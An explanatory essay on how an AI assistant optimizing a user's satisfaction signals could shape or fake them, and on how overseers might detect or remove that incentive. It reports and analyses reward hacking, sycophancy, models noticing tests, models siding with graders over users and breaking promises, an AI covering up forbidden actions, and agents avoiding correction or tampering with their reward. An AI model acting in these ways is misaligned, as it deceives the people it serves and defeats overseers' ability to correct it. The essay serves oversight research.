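A warning sign also has to persuade the people who decide whether to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the training reward, and that this probably contributed to the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but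 some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' doubts deserved more weight than their number suggested, because the testers had judged the model by a different standard from the users.

Disagreement among signals is a poor warning sign by itself, because signals often disagree even when the AI hasn't shaped them. In the worked example with four independent signals, 59% of satisfied people and 75% of unsatisfied people have a mixture of positive and negative results. If the AI then makes all four signals positive for one unsatisfied person in five, the share of unsatisfied people with mixed results drops to 60%. Mixed results are then about equally common in both groups, so they barely help identify who is satisfied.

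Knowing which signal is hardest to influence helps a great deal. Suppose the AI can fake three of the four signals for those people but can't influence the fourth. Someone whose only negative is on the fourth signal has a 40% chance of being satisfied, while someone whose only negative is on one of the other three has an 87% chance. A majority vote would treat the two cases alike. The overseers should also watch for changes over time, since a survey that improves while the other signals stay the same is more suspicious than one that has always disagreed with them.

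### Training an AI to avoid disagreement

The assistant's makers may be tempted to use the alarm in training and reduce the reward whenever the signals diverge. The assistant could respond by improving people's lives, which would raise all the signals. But it could also start coaching Marta's sister too, because her honest worry now reduces its reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried a mild form of this penalty by subtracting a measure of the reward models' disagreement from their average score. The results were similar to those from a plain average. A penalty for disagreement can't discourage an answer that all the reward models wrongly score highly.

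Other researchers have used agreement as the whole reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers the same question many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that this can improve a model at first and then make its performance collapse as it learns to exploit its own votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model trained for agreement on science questions gave "0" as its final answer to a problem about sugar solutions and another about a turning wheel. Its working contained the right answers, but it received full reward for "0", which was easier to agree on.

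*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on its own majority answers to questions about charts. On kinds of chart left out of training, the model's single-image accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points in all five runs, but its agreement with itself became a better guide to which answers were right. On scatter plots, where the majority had often been wrong from the start, training entrenched the model's wrong answers.

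Training a model on agreement can sometimes work well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared the direction in which majority voting pushes a model with the direction in which true answers would. In a setting where the majority was wrong only 7.5% of the time, the two were almost identical, scoring 0.997 where 1 is a perfect match. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that training for agreement between a question and a rephrased version of it stayed stable when plain majority voting collapsed. Rephrasing makes some tricks harder because the answer has to stay the same when the wording changes, though a model that always answers "0" would still pass.

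These experiments concern repeated answers from one model, not reports from a woman, her sister and her diary, so they are only a rough guide to Marta's case. They do suggest that the outcome depends on whether most of the signals are accurate when training begins. If they are, rewarding agreement will mostly push the assistant towards improving lives. If the assistant has already shaped most of them, training will teach it to make the remaining accurate signal match the others. Agreement is then no longer evidence that Marta is satisfied, because the assistant produces it either way.

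The makers could keep the alarm out of training and use it only to decide which cases to investigate. But if they scrap every version of the assistant that sets it off, they are still selecting for versions that avoid disagreement between the signals, by whatever means.

Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the evaluator correct answers helped more than adding judges. When they showed it the correct answer in 10% of cases, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly. Nobody has correct answers about Marta's life to give an evaluator, so the nearest substitute would be a signal that the assistant can't influence.

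## Which signals lie outside the AI's reach

A signal that the assistant couldn't influence would be a poor guide to what it did to Marta. Her date of birth, for example, would be the same whether the assistant had found her a better life, talked her out of wanting one or never been switched on, so nobody could use it to work out which happened. A signal can reveal the effect of the assistant's actions only if it responds to them, and the assistant can influence any signal that does.

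*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which arrows run from an AI's decisions to the things those decisions can affect. If no chain of arrows leads from a decision to a quantity, the quantity can't depend on that decision, but a chain shows only that it might. A diagram can therefore prove that a signal won't respond to the assistant, but not that it will respond usefully.

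So the overseers should ask for less than complete immunity. They need a signal that the AI can move only by improving Marta's life.

### Fixed facts that predict the effect

One objection to this argument is that a fact that never changes can still predict how someone will respond. Lousdal (2018), in *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation*, mentions that statins, which lower cholesterol, work better in patients whose cholesterol is high. The drug can't alter a reading taken before treatment, but a high reading still gives a doctor more reason to think the drug helped.

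The same could be true of loneliness. A careful trial might find that the assistant helped 40 of 50 people who were lonely beforehand, but only 15 of 50 who were not. Overseers who knew that Marta was lonely before using it could then put the chance that it helped her at 80%, compared with 55% for users in general.

The objection is correct, and a fixed fact can carry information about the effect. But her loneliness is informative only because somebody measured how lonely people fared, using a signal that did respond to the assistant. The prediction is also the same for all 50 lonely people, including the 10 whom the assistant didn't help. And it can go out of date without anyone noticing. If an update leads the assistant to stop finding company for lonely people and start persuading them that they don't want any, perhaps only 20% of them will be better off, but the overseers will still predict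 80%.

Fixed facts are more useful as a baseline. A surveyor measures how far a building has sunk against a mark on solid rock because the mark doesn't move, but she also has to look at the building.

### The exclusion condition

Economists and epidemiologists use a method with a similar requirement, called instrumental variables. Say a researcher wants to know whether joining a choir makes people happier. She can't compare singers with everyone else, because cheerful people may be more likely to join. So she mails an invitation to a random half of the town. 40% of those invited join, compared with 10% of the rest. Average happiness is 6.6 in the invited half and 6.3 in the other. The invitation raised average happiness by 0.3 points and the share of people in the choir by 0.3, so joining raised happiness by 0.3/0.3, or one point, among those the invitation persuaded.

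The invitation is the instrument, and Lousdal lists three basic conditions an instrument must meet. Here, it must affect whether people join, share no causes with their happiness (which the random posting ensures), and affect happiness only through the choir, which is the exclusion condition. If getting a friendly letter itself cheers people up by 0.1 points on average, the choir accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.3 points, and the true benefit of joining is 0.67 points. The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If the letter had raised membership by only 10 percentage points, the same 0.1 would have added a full point to the estimate.

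The overseers need the assistant's intervention to affect the signal only through Marta's satisfaction:

```
The invitation:  letter → choir → happiness
The assistant:   intervention → satisfaction → signal
```

A sign of satisfaction stops being informative about a person's welfare if the AI can change the sign without changing the welfare. Editing Marta's file would change the sign in this way. On an objective list theory, so would changing her outlook, but a hedonist would say her welfare had improved if the change gave her more pleasure.

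Doctors face a related problem when they test a drug by measuring cholesterol, since heart attacks take years to study. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that the drug's whole effect on heart attacks should ideally pass through cholesterol. The doctors try to predict a later step in the causal chain, while Marta's overseers try to infer an earlier step from the final one.

Lousdal notes that data alone can't verify the exclusion condition, but *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* (Labrecque and Swanson, 2018) describes ways to refute it. In one example, researchers using a gene linked to malaria as an instrument tested the condition in countries without malaria. The gene can't act through malaria there, so if it still predicts the outcome, it must do so by another route.

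The overseers could likewise look at users whose lives the assistant has had no chance to improve. If people rate their finances higher in the first week, before anyone's income or debts have changed, the assistant has raised the ratings without improving the finances. The test is less useful for mood, because one kind conversation might improve it within the hour.

The overseers could also ask users about things the assistant can't change. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines a negative control outcome as one that the treatment doesn't cause but that is open to the same bias. For example, the overseers could ask users how noisy their street is and measure the noise with meters. If users report quieter streets while the meters show no change, the assistant has probably made them more inclined to give favourable answers.

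A control is useful only if it is subject to the same bias as the measure it checks. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) criticize a study that tracked potassium levels in patients' blood and used bone fractures as the control. Closer monitoring finds more cases of high potassium, because the condition usually has no symptoms, but people with a broken leg go to hospital however closely they are monitored. The fractures therefore couldn't reveal whether monitoring had distorted the potassium results. Asking Marta how many rooms her flat has would be just as useless as a control, because being content doesn't lead people to exaggerate that number.

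With enough negative controls, researchers can estimate the typical bias and correct for it, provided the result they care about has the same sort of bias as the controls. That assumption is often reasonable in drug studies. But an AI optimizing the satisfaction score may influence answers to the satisfaction question without affecting answers to the control question about noise, and then none of the controls will show the bias.

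No available signal is likely to meet the exclusion condition perfectly, but the overseers can still compare signals by how hard it would be for the AI to improve each one without making Marta more satisfied.

### Records from before the AI

The assistant couldn't have influenced what Marta wrote before it existed. It also couldn't alter the letters in her sister's attic without someone to break in and forge the changes. Digital records are less safe, because an assistant that manages her email could delete some messages and leave the rest. The overseers can protect against this by storing copies in an archive the assistant can't access.

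These records don't show how she is now, whatever one makes of her old wishes. Their best use may be to show whether a difference between groups existed before the assistant did. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* describes this check for medical treatments, in which researchers look at whether patients had the outcome before treatment. Suppose users of the assistant rate their lives at 7.2 on average, and people who chose not to use it rate theirs at 6.7. If old surveys show the same two groups at 7.0 and 6.5 before anyone had an assistant, the half-point gap is no evidence that it helped.

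The assistant can't change that earlier gap, so the check is very hard to defeat. But it will get harder to use, because the old surveys become less informative about people as they age and contain nothing about people born later.

### People the AI leaves alone

A control group shows what would have happened to the signal without the assistant. Suppose a random half of volunteers get the assistant and end with an average satisfaction rating of 8.1, while the rest end at 6.9. The assistant then raised the average rating by 1.2 points, and the comparison rules out a good summer or a recovering economy as the cause. It doesn't show whether the assistant changed people's lives, the people themselves, or how they report their satisfaction, because the higher ratings still come from people the assistant influenced.

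The overseers should choose at random who goes without the assistant, rather than rely on people who decline it. Lousdal notes that people who choose preventive treatment are generally healthier than people who don't, which can make the treatment look better than it is. People who refuse an AI assistant when all their friends have one are probably unusual too.

Even a randomly chosen group without the assistant can change through contact with users, as in the earlier example of career ambition. The size of the resulting error depends on how the overseers hand out the assistant. In a simple model with invented figures, using the assistant lowers a person's career ambition by 20 points. Contact with users lowers anyone's ambition by up to 12 points, in proportion to the share of their acquaintances who use the assistant. For users, this adds to the 20-point drop.

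| Who gets the assistant | Change in users | Change in untreated people | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people in each town | −26 | −6 | −20 |
| Everyone in half of the towns, with one acquaintance in six in the other kind of town | −30 | −2 | −28 |
| Everyone in half of the towns, with no contact between the two kinds | −32 | 0 | −32 |

Giving the assistant to whole towns brings the measured effect closer to the full 32 points. But a trial with 20 towns has only 20 units to compare, however many people live in them, and hardly any towns are isolated from each other, since people in different towns watch the same films and may work for the same employer. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect assistants to change how people cooperate and want developers to consider non-users as well as users. They also point out that most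 evaluations cover only the AI model and may therefore miss its effects on society.

An AI can also look better by making the untreated people worse off, even through ordinary tasks. If assistants arrange their users' dinners with one another, people without an assistant will get fewer invitations, and the users will seem happier by comparison.

### Secret and randomly chosen measures

If the assistant doesn't know how the overseers will judge Marta, it can't concentrate on one measure. The overseers could publish a list of 50 possible measures and draw five at random at the end of the year. If the assistant has shaped 10 of the 50, the chance that all five come from those 10 is about 1 in 8,400. If it has shaped 40, the chance is 31%, and it would have to shape 49 to reach 90%.

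These odds protect well against an assistant that has to falsify each measure separately, but poorly against what Marta's assistant did. A year of talk that changes her outlook will shift most of the 50 measures at once, and doing this is no harder with 50 measures than with one.

Keeping the measure secret is a weaker safeguard than choosing it at random. If developers keep the versions of the assistant that score best on a secret measure, they still select for whatever raises the score. An AI that has read the research on wellbeing could also guess most of the likely questions.

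The AI may also notice when measurement is taking place. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of AI models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Noticing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In one study, OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to game tests heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat informative. These were tests of the AI, whereas Marta's overseers would interview her. Her assistant could easily notice the interview, since the appointment might be in the calendar it keeps for her.

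### Measuring after the assistant has gone

The overseers could take the assistant away and question Marta three months later. The assistant could then no longer time the survey, suggest answers, or adapt to questions it hadn't foreseen. But her score might fall or stay high whether or not her life had improved.

| | Her score falls | Her score holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Her life had improved | The assistant was providing the help itself, as a good carer does | She still has the job and friends it found her |
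| Her life had not improved | The coaching wears off | Her wants stay changed |

Marta's score might drop from nine to eight after the assistant is removed. The drop could mean that its coaching has worn off or that she is sad to lose it. The remaining eight is no easier to interpret, because the assistant may have permanently lowered her expectations. A drop also counts less against the assistant if she had come to depend on real help, just as a wheelchair user's unhappiness without the chair doesn't show that the chair was useless.

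Withdrawing the assistant is still a useful way to find out whether a high satisfaction score needs daily maintenance. The test becomes riskier when the makers keep whichever version has the best scores three months after withdrawal. This selects against daily coaching, whose effects at least wear off, and favors lasting changes, which include new friendships but also a permanent loss of interest in moving house.

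An assistant that knows when it will have to leave can also prepare for it, for example by steering Marta towards friends who have assistants of their own. A randomly chosen date would make this harder, though an assistant could still prepare from its first day.

### Survival and health

Whether a person is satisfied is easier to misreport than whether she is alive. Núñez and Matthews rank medical outcomes by how easily knowledge of the treatment can distort the record. Death from any cause is the hardest to distort, followed by death from a particular cause and then emergencies such as a major stroke. Anxiety, headaches and other complaints that patients report themselves are the easiest, and Marta's satisfaction score would belong with these.

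Núñez and Matthews separate what happens to a patient from what gets recorded, since a treatment can change either. One trial randomly assigned some participants to wear surgical masks in public and sent out a questionnaire about symptoms two weeks later. The mask group reported fewer symptoms, and the reported benefit was largest among those who already believed in masks. Núñez and Matthews suggest that some mask wearers may have felt protected and so not attributed a sniffle to infection.

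Medical records can mislead in the same way. In another study, people who started taking statins had more diagnoses of diabetes, perhaps partly because they saw doctors more often. An assistant could have the opposite effect on diagnoses of depression. If it comforts Marta so well that she never mentions her low mood to a doctor, the number of diagnoses falls even if she is as depressed as before.

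Deaths can reveal harm that an easier measure misses. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials of 1989 and 1992, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, as doctors hoped, but increased deaths. In a trial of patients with severe sepsis, another drug improved recovery from shock within 72 hours but raised mortality.

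Still, an outcome that is hard to fake may be easy to raise without making anyone more satisfied. An AI that wanted people to live longer could talk them out of riding motorcycles, climbing mountains and driving long distances to see family. The records would be accurate and the extra years real, but survival would have risen through something other than greater satisfaction, which the exclusion condition forbids. People can also be miserable for decades while in excellent health.

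Deaths are also a slow measure. A town of 10,000 people might have 100 deaths a year, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 10, so a real change of 5% would be hard to see. Marta's own death will add only one observation, and it will come too late to help her. Her overseers should treat survival and health mainly as a warning sign of severe harm.

### Brain and body measures

A blood test or a brain scan doesn't depend on what Marta chooses to say, so an assistant that only coaches her answers won't affect it. But researchers learn what these measurements mean by comparing them with people's reports or behaviour. If they train a scanner to predict life satisfaction scores, its predictions will have the same flaws as the scores.

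The assistant can also affect Marta's body by changing her outlook. If she is calmer because she has given up on the bus line, she may well sleep better and have a slower pulse. A hedonist would welcome these signs as evidence of how she feels, but they don't show whether she has given up too much.

An AI with more direct access to a signal could change it without even changing its outlook. Everitt and colleagues compare an AI that tampers with its own reward to the rats that kept stimulating their own brains. A measure of activity in the stimulated area might have suggested that those rats were doing very well, however little they enjoyed it. Similarly, a drug that slows the heart can make an anxious person look calm on a smartwatch.

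Direct access is hard for an assistant that can only talk, because it would have to get hold of drugs or devices and persuade someone to use them. It is much easier for an AI that already manages Marta's prescriptions or adjusts an implant. Altering the readings on their way from the watch to the overseers, without affecting her body, may be easiest of all.

### What the AI itself knows

An assistant that plans its conversations with Marta needs some way to predict how she will react. If it has an internal estimate of whether she is satisfied or merely inert, the overseers could try to read that estimate. It would be valuable because the assistant took part in every conversation and knows which answers it coached, so it has no reason to be misled by them as Marta's sister might be.

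Obtaining such an estimate is a case of what AI researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows even when nobody can check. Asking the assistant isn't enough. The makers might train it to answer questions about 1,000 people whose condition they know. An assistant that reports its own estimate will get these right, but so will one that works out what the overseers believe and repeats it. The two would give different answers only about people the overseers have misjudged, and the training can't include those people, because the makers would have the wrong answers for them.

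Interpretability researchers try to look inside the model instead. One of the simplest tools is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains using cats as an example. A researcher prompts a model about cats in various contexts and averages the activity of its artificial neurons. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents cats. The overseers could look for a direction that separates satisfied people from inert ones, but they would need examples of each, and they have no reliable way to tell them apart. If they used only obvious cases, such as delighted newlyweds and people in deep depression, they might get a probe for cheerfulness.

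A newer tool needs no such examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and didn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and they mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

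The tool also detected signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. Marta's overseers hope for a similar gap between what the assistant says about her and what it has worked out. But a suspicion of being tested is much simpler to detect than a judgment about how someone's life is going.

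The assistant may not have made such a judgment. If its makers reward it for high survey scores, it needs to predict that Marta will answer "nine", and it can do that without distinguishing contentment from inertia. Even if it does distinguish them, its idea of a good life may differ from the one the overseers chose.

Researchers disagree about how quickly interpretability tools will improve. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported that most neurons in modern language models are understandable, and that roughly 90% of the units in a preliminary audit of one model had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but doesn't think it shows that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Some caution is reasonable, since Astral Codex Ten recounts that an earlier way of mapping models' concepts generally did no better than simpler methods at practical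 tasks such as lie detection.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because the newest models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift by the end of 2025, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

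For now, a reading of the assistant's internal activity could give Marta's overseers a reason to investigate, but it couldn't reassure them that she is satisfied. Like the alarm based on disagreement between signals, such a reading would become less useful if the makers used it in training.

### Limited and unlimited reach

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the AI agents of the time mostly couldn't tamper seriously with their rewards. That is less reassuring now that Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. But breaking into one system is still much easier than altering a person's whole record. An assistant like Marta's would have to get into the archive, falsify the blood tests, deal with the people in the next town and keep the results consistent, without anyone noticing.

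If each of 20 separate acts has a 5% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Today's overseers can therefore gain a good deal by choosing signals that the AI would have to falsify one at a time, in places where it has little access. This helps much less against an assistant that changes Marta's outlook, because the assistant needs only the conversations she already expects to have with it.

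A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, might reduce the chance of exposure to 0.1% per act, so the chance that any of the 20 acts exposes it would be only about 2%. It might also find all 20 so easy that the effort no longer matters, or leave all the records unchanged and persuade the overseers to misread them.

Even such an AI couldn't change the letters Marta wrote ten years ago, though it might destroy every copy. It also couldn't know how a fair die will land next December. But neither the letters nor the die roll depends on how she is now. The overseers could roll the die to choose among 50 measures that do depend on it, but the AI might already have shaped all of them.

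## Removing the AI's reason to shape the signals

An AI that could shape all 50 measures won't necessarily do so. Marta's assistant could also redesign her firm's letterhead, but it has nothing to gain from that. If the overseers can't take away the assistant's ability to shape the signals, they can try to make sure it gains nothing by doing so.

### Checks and targets

The overseers can use a survey as a check, reading the results to learn how people are doing but keeping them out of the assistant's training. Or the makers can use it as a target, training the assistant to produce high scores. Training rewards the assistant for coaching Marta's answers only if the survey is a target.

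But nobody would keep running a survey that never led to anything. When the results are bad, the makers will want to retrain or replace the assistant, so the results affect which assistants exist. Suppose the makers have 100 versions, of which 20 improve people's lives, 10 coach people's answers and 70 do neither. In the survey, 80% of the helpful versions pass, along with 90% of the coaching ones and 20% of the rest. The makers scrap the failures, copy the versions that passed until they have 100 again, and repeat.

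| | Helpful | Coaching | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| After 1 round | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| After 3 rounds | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| After 10 rounds | 38% | 62% | 0% |

The survey is very useful for the first three rounds because it removes the versions that do nothing. After that, it mostly favours versions that coach people over versions that help them. This can happen even though the makers never trained any version on the survey, and no version has to know the survey exists. A version that does know could also coach people deliberately so that the makers keep it.

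The overseers can reduce this pressure by rarely acting on the survey and by investigating why a version failed instead of simply copying the ones that passed. They can't remove it entirely unless they are willing to ignore bad results.

### Models that side with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behaviour looks the same either way when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

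Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader preferred, the model was following the grader rather than users. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. One model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

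Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two. The results changed much less across snapshots when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

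In another experiment, the grader's position on honesty conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| It had read that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
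| It had read that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty scored well, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

An assistant with this tendency might describe Marta's condition accurately as long as it believed its makers were scoring accuracy. Retraining might not remove the tendency. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing bad behaviour may only change what a model believes graders reward in that setting. If the makers penalize the assistant for coaching survey answers, it may learn that they inspect surveys and try to influence Marta's sister instead.

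The o3 experiments involved code and reports, not anyone's wellbeing, and OpenAI had not yet given these snapshots safety training. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

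### Asking one of two friends

The assistant's makers might have it learn from people what would be good for Marta instead of giving it a fixed score. But an AI that pursues a goal while still learning what the goal is can gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens. Its example, which adapts easily to Marta, is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.

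Suppose the assistant has to find out whether she is content. If she is, it has to leave her life alone, which is easy and earns it 10 points. If she isn't, it has to help her change her life, which is hard and earns it 1 point. It asks either Ruth, who plays in the orchestra, or Tom, who lives next door, and treats the answer as final.

| What the assistant knows beforehand | Chance of concluding "content" if it asks Ruth | If it asks Tom | The learning process is |
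|---|---|---|---|
| The friends agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each friend's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | unriggable, but influenceable |
| Ruth will say "content" and Tom will say "discontent" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

The definitions need some notation. A reward function R assigns points to outcomes, and here there is one for "content" and one for "discontent". Let h be the full record of what the assistant did and saw, π its policy for choosing actions, and μ a way the world might be. The learning process is a rule P(R | h), which gives the probability of each reward function after any record. The expected conclusion under a policy is the average reward function it leads to:

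E(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if E(π) is the same for every policy, from the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. It is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the world, gives the same conclusions:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

An assistant with an uninfluenceable process is estimating a fact that its actions don't change. When the friends agree, that fact is what they both think, and the assistant can learn it by asking either one.

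When their answers are independent, no such fact exists. In one possible world, Ruth would say "content" and Tom would say "discontent". If the assistant asks Ruth, it concludes "content" with certainty. It can't rule out this world, so the rule must assign "content" to it. If the assistant asks Tom instead, the same reasoning requires the rule to assign "discontent" to the same world, which is a contradiction. The assistant's choice of friend therefore affects the conclusion, but the assistant can't steer it toward a preferred answer because it doesn't know what either friend will say.

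When the assistant knows that the friends disagree, it can choose its conclusion by choosing whom to ask. It will ask Ruth, because that earns 10 points instead of 1. It will ask her even if doing so loses it a point whichever goal is right, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable learning process never accepts this kind of loss, where another policy would certainly have scored higher on every reward function the AI might learn.

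A riggable process can also give an AI a reason not to ask. If both friends would say "discontent", asking earns the assistant 1 point. If it asks nobody, it stays undecided, and leaving Marta alone is worth 5 points, half of 10. Armstrong and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulation of the career example, where a simple learning program avoided the parents when both would have said "doctor" and went straight for the banker's money.

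A process can meet any of these definitions and still reach a false conclusion. The friends' agreement protects Marta only if the assistant can't talk to them beforehand. If the assistant can persuade Tom that she is content before asking him, the process is riggable again.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that preventing an AI from pushing its conclusion in one direction is not enough. A fair coin decides whether the AI plays white or black, and its reward function is meant to favour whichever side it plays. Before the toss, the AI can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does, it will earn its reward when its opponent wins.

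The AI has a 50% chance of a reward for white's victory with or without the swap, so the learning process is unriggable. But the AI still gains by swapping, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

A survey could go wrong in the same way if the assistant could swap the labels "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" on the form. If half the people were satisfied, the survey would still report 50% satisfaction, but every person's answer would be recorded wrongly. Overseers who check for tampering by looking for a shift in the average would not detect the swap.

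### What people would have said without the AI

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI is told to pursue the goal that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The AI can't change that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it is told to pursue the goal the envelope *would have* contained an hour from now had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

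In general, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and asks what the learning process would have concluded if the AI had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The result depends on the world and the default, but not on what the AI does. In the simulation where both parents would say "doctor", a version of the program using this method went directly for the doctor's stethoscope. It scored 0.9 by the correct reward function, while the version that avoided its parents scored −0.1.

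However, the choice of default can decide the answer. In the simulation, the default policy was to visit the mother, so her opinion was correct by definition. If Ruth would say Marta is content and Tom would say she is discontent, the correct answer becomes that of whichever friend the assistant asks by default. The method therefore moves the choice between the friends from the assistant to the designer.

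For a survey, the natural default is that Marta never had an assistant. The assistant would aim to satisfy the Marta who would have filled in the form without one, so coaching the real Marta would not help it. Nobody can observe that Marta's answers, so the assistant has to predict them, perhaps from a group of people who don't have the assistant. The proof assumes that the AI's actions don't affect the answer it is trying to predict, but they can still affect the evidence behind the prediction, for instance if the assistant's users influence friends in that group.

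Everitt and colleagues point out two more drawbacks. An AI trying to learn what someone would have said may press them for information, or even interrogate them. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. If Marta complains in the eighth month that the assistant's reminders make her feel like a child, it may disregard the complaint because she wouldn't have made it if she had never had an assistant.

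Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, which is difficult for something as poorly understood as a good life.

### Avoiding correction

Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for an AI's influence on the training or updating of its own reward function. This differs from falsifying the reward function's inputs, such as a camera picture or a survey answer. In their example, a program collects rocks and diamonds on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the program walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The program can also walk around the user, or step on two tiles that change the reward function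 directly. A program that maximizes the reward it receives will set the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect everything.

If Marta's assistant discouraged her from attending an interview where its makers might learn that its idea of her wellbeing was wrong, that would be equivalent to walking around the user.

One remedy is to have the AI judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it has no reason to bring about a more generous one. But an AI that predicts how a correction would change its later actions will judge the change to be for the worse, because it still uses its current reward function. In the example, such a program leaves the tiles alone but still avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider a program that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. It expects no gain or loss from being corrected, so it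 neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. However, it also doesn't prepare for corrections, and may get into a position from which it can't achieve the new goal.

The proof for this kind of program assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the AI does. This is plausible for a file on a server, but Marta's outlook also affects whom she calls and whether she applies for jobs. She would be easier to manage if she wanted less, so if her outlook determines the reward, the assistant can gain by changing it, even if it never expects the reward function itself to change.

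### No credit for changed wants

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow for this possibility. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's preferences are a good example. Instead of trying to reward the right preferences, they give the AI no credit for any effect that runs through them:

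```
action → circumstances → rating     counts
action → wants → rating             does not count
```

Suppose Marta's rating is 10 minus the gap between what she wants and what she has. She wants 8 and has 2, so her rating is 4. A job near her sister would raise what she has from 2 to 4, and her rating to 6. A year of persuasion would lower what she wants from 8 to 3, and raise her rating to 9. An ordinary wellbeing-maximizing AI would therefore choose persuasion. Under a path-specific objective, the assistant scores each action using the wants she would have had after some default action. If she would have wanted 8, the job still scores 6 but persuasion scores only 4, so the assistant looks for a job for her.

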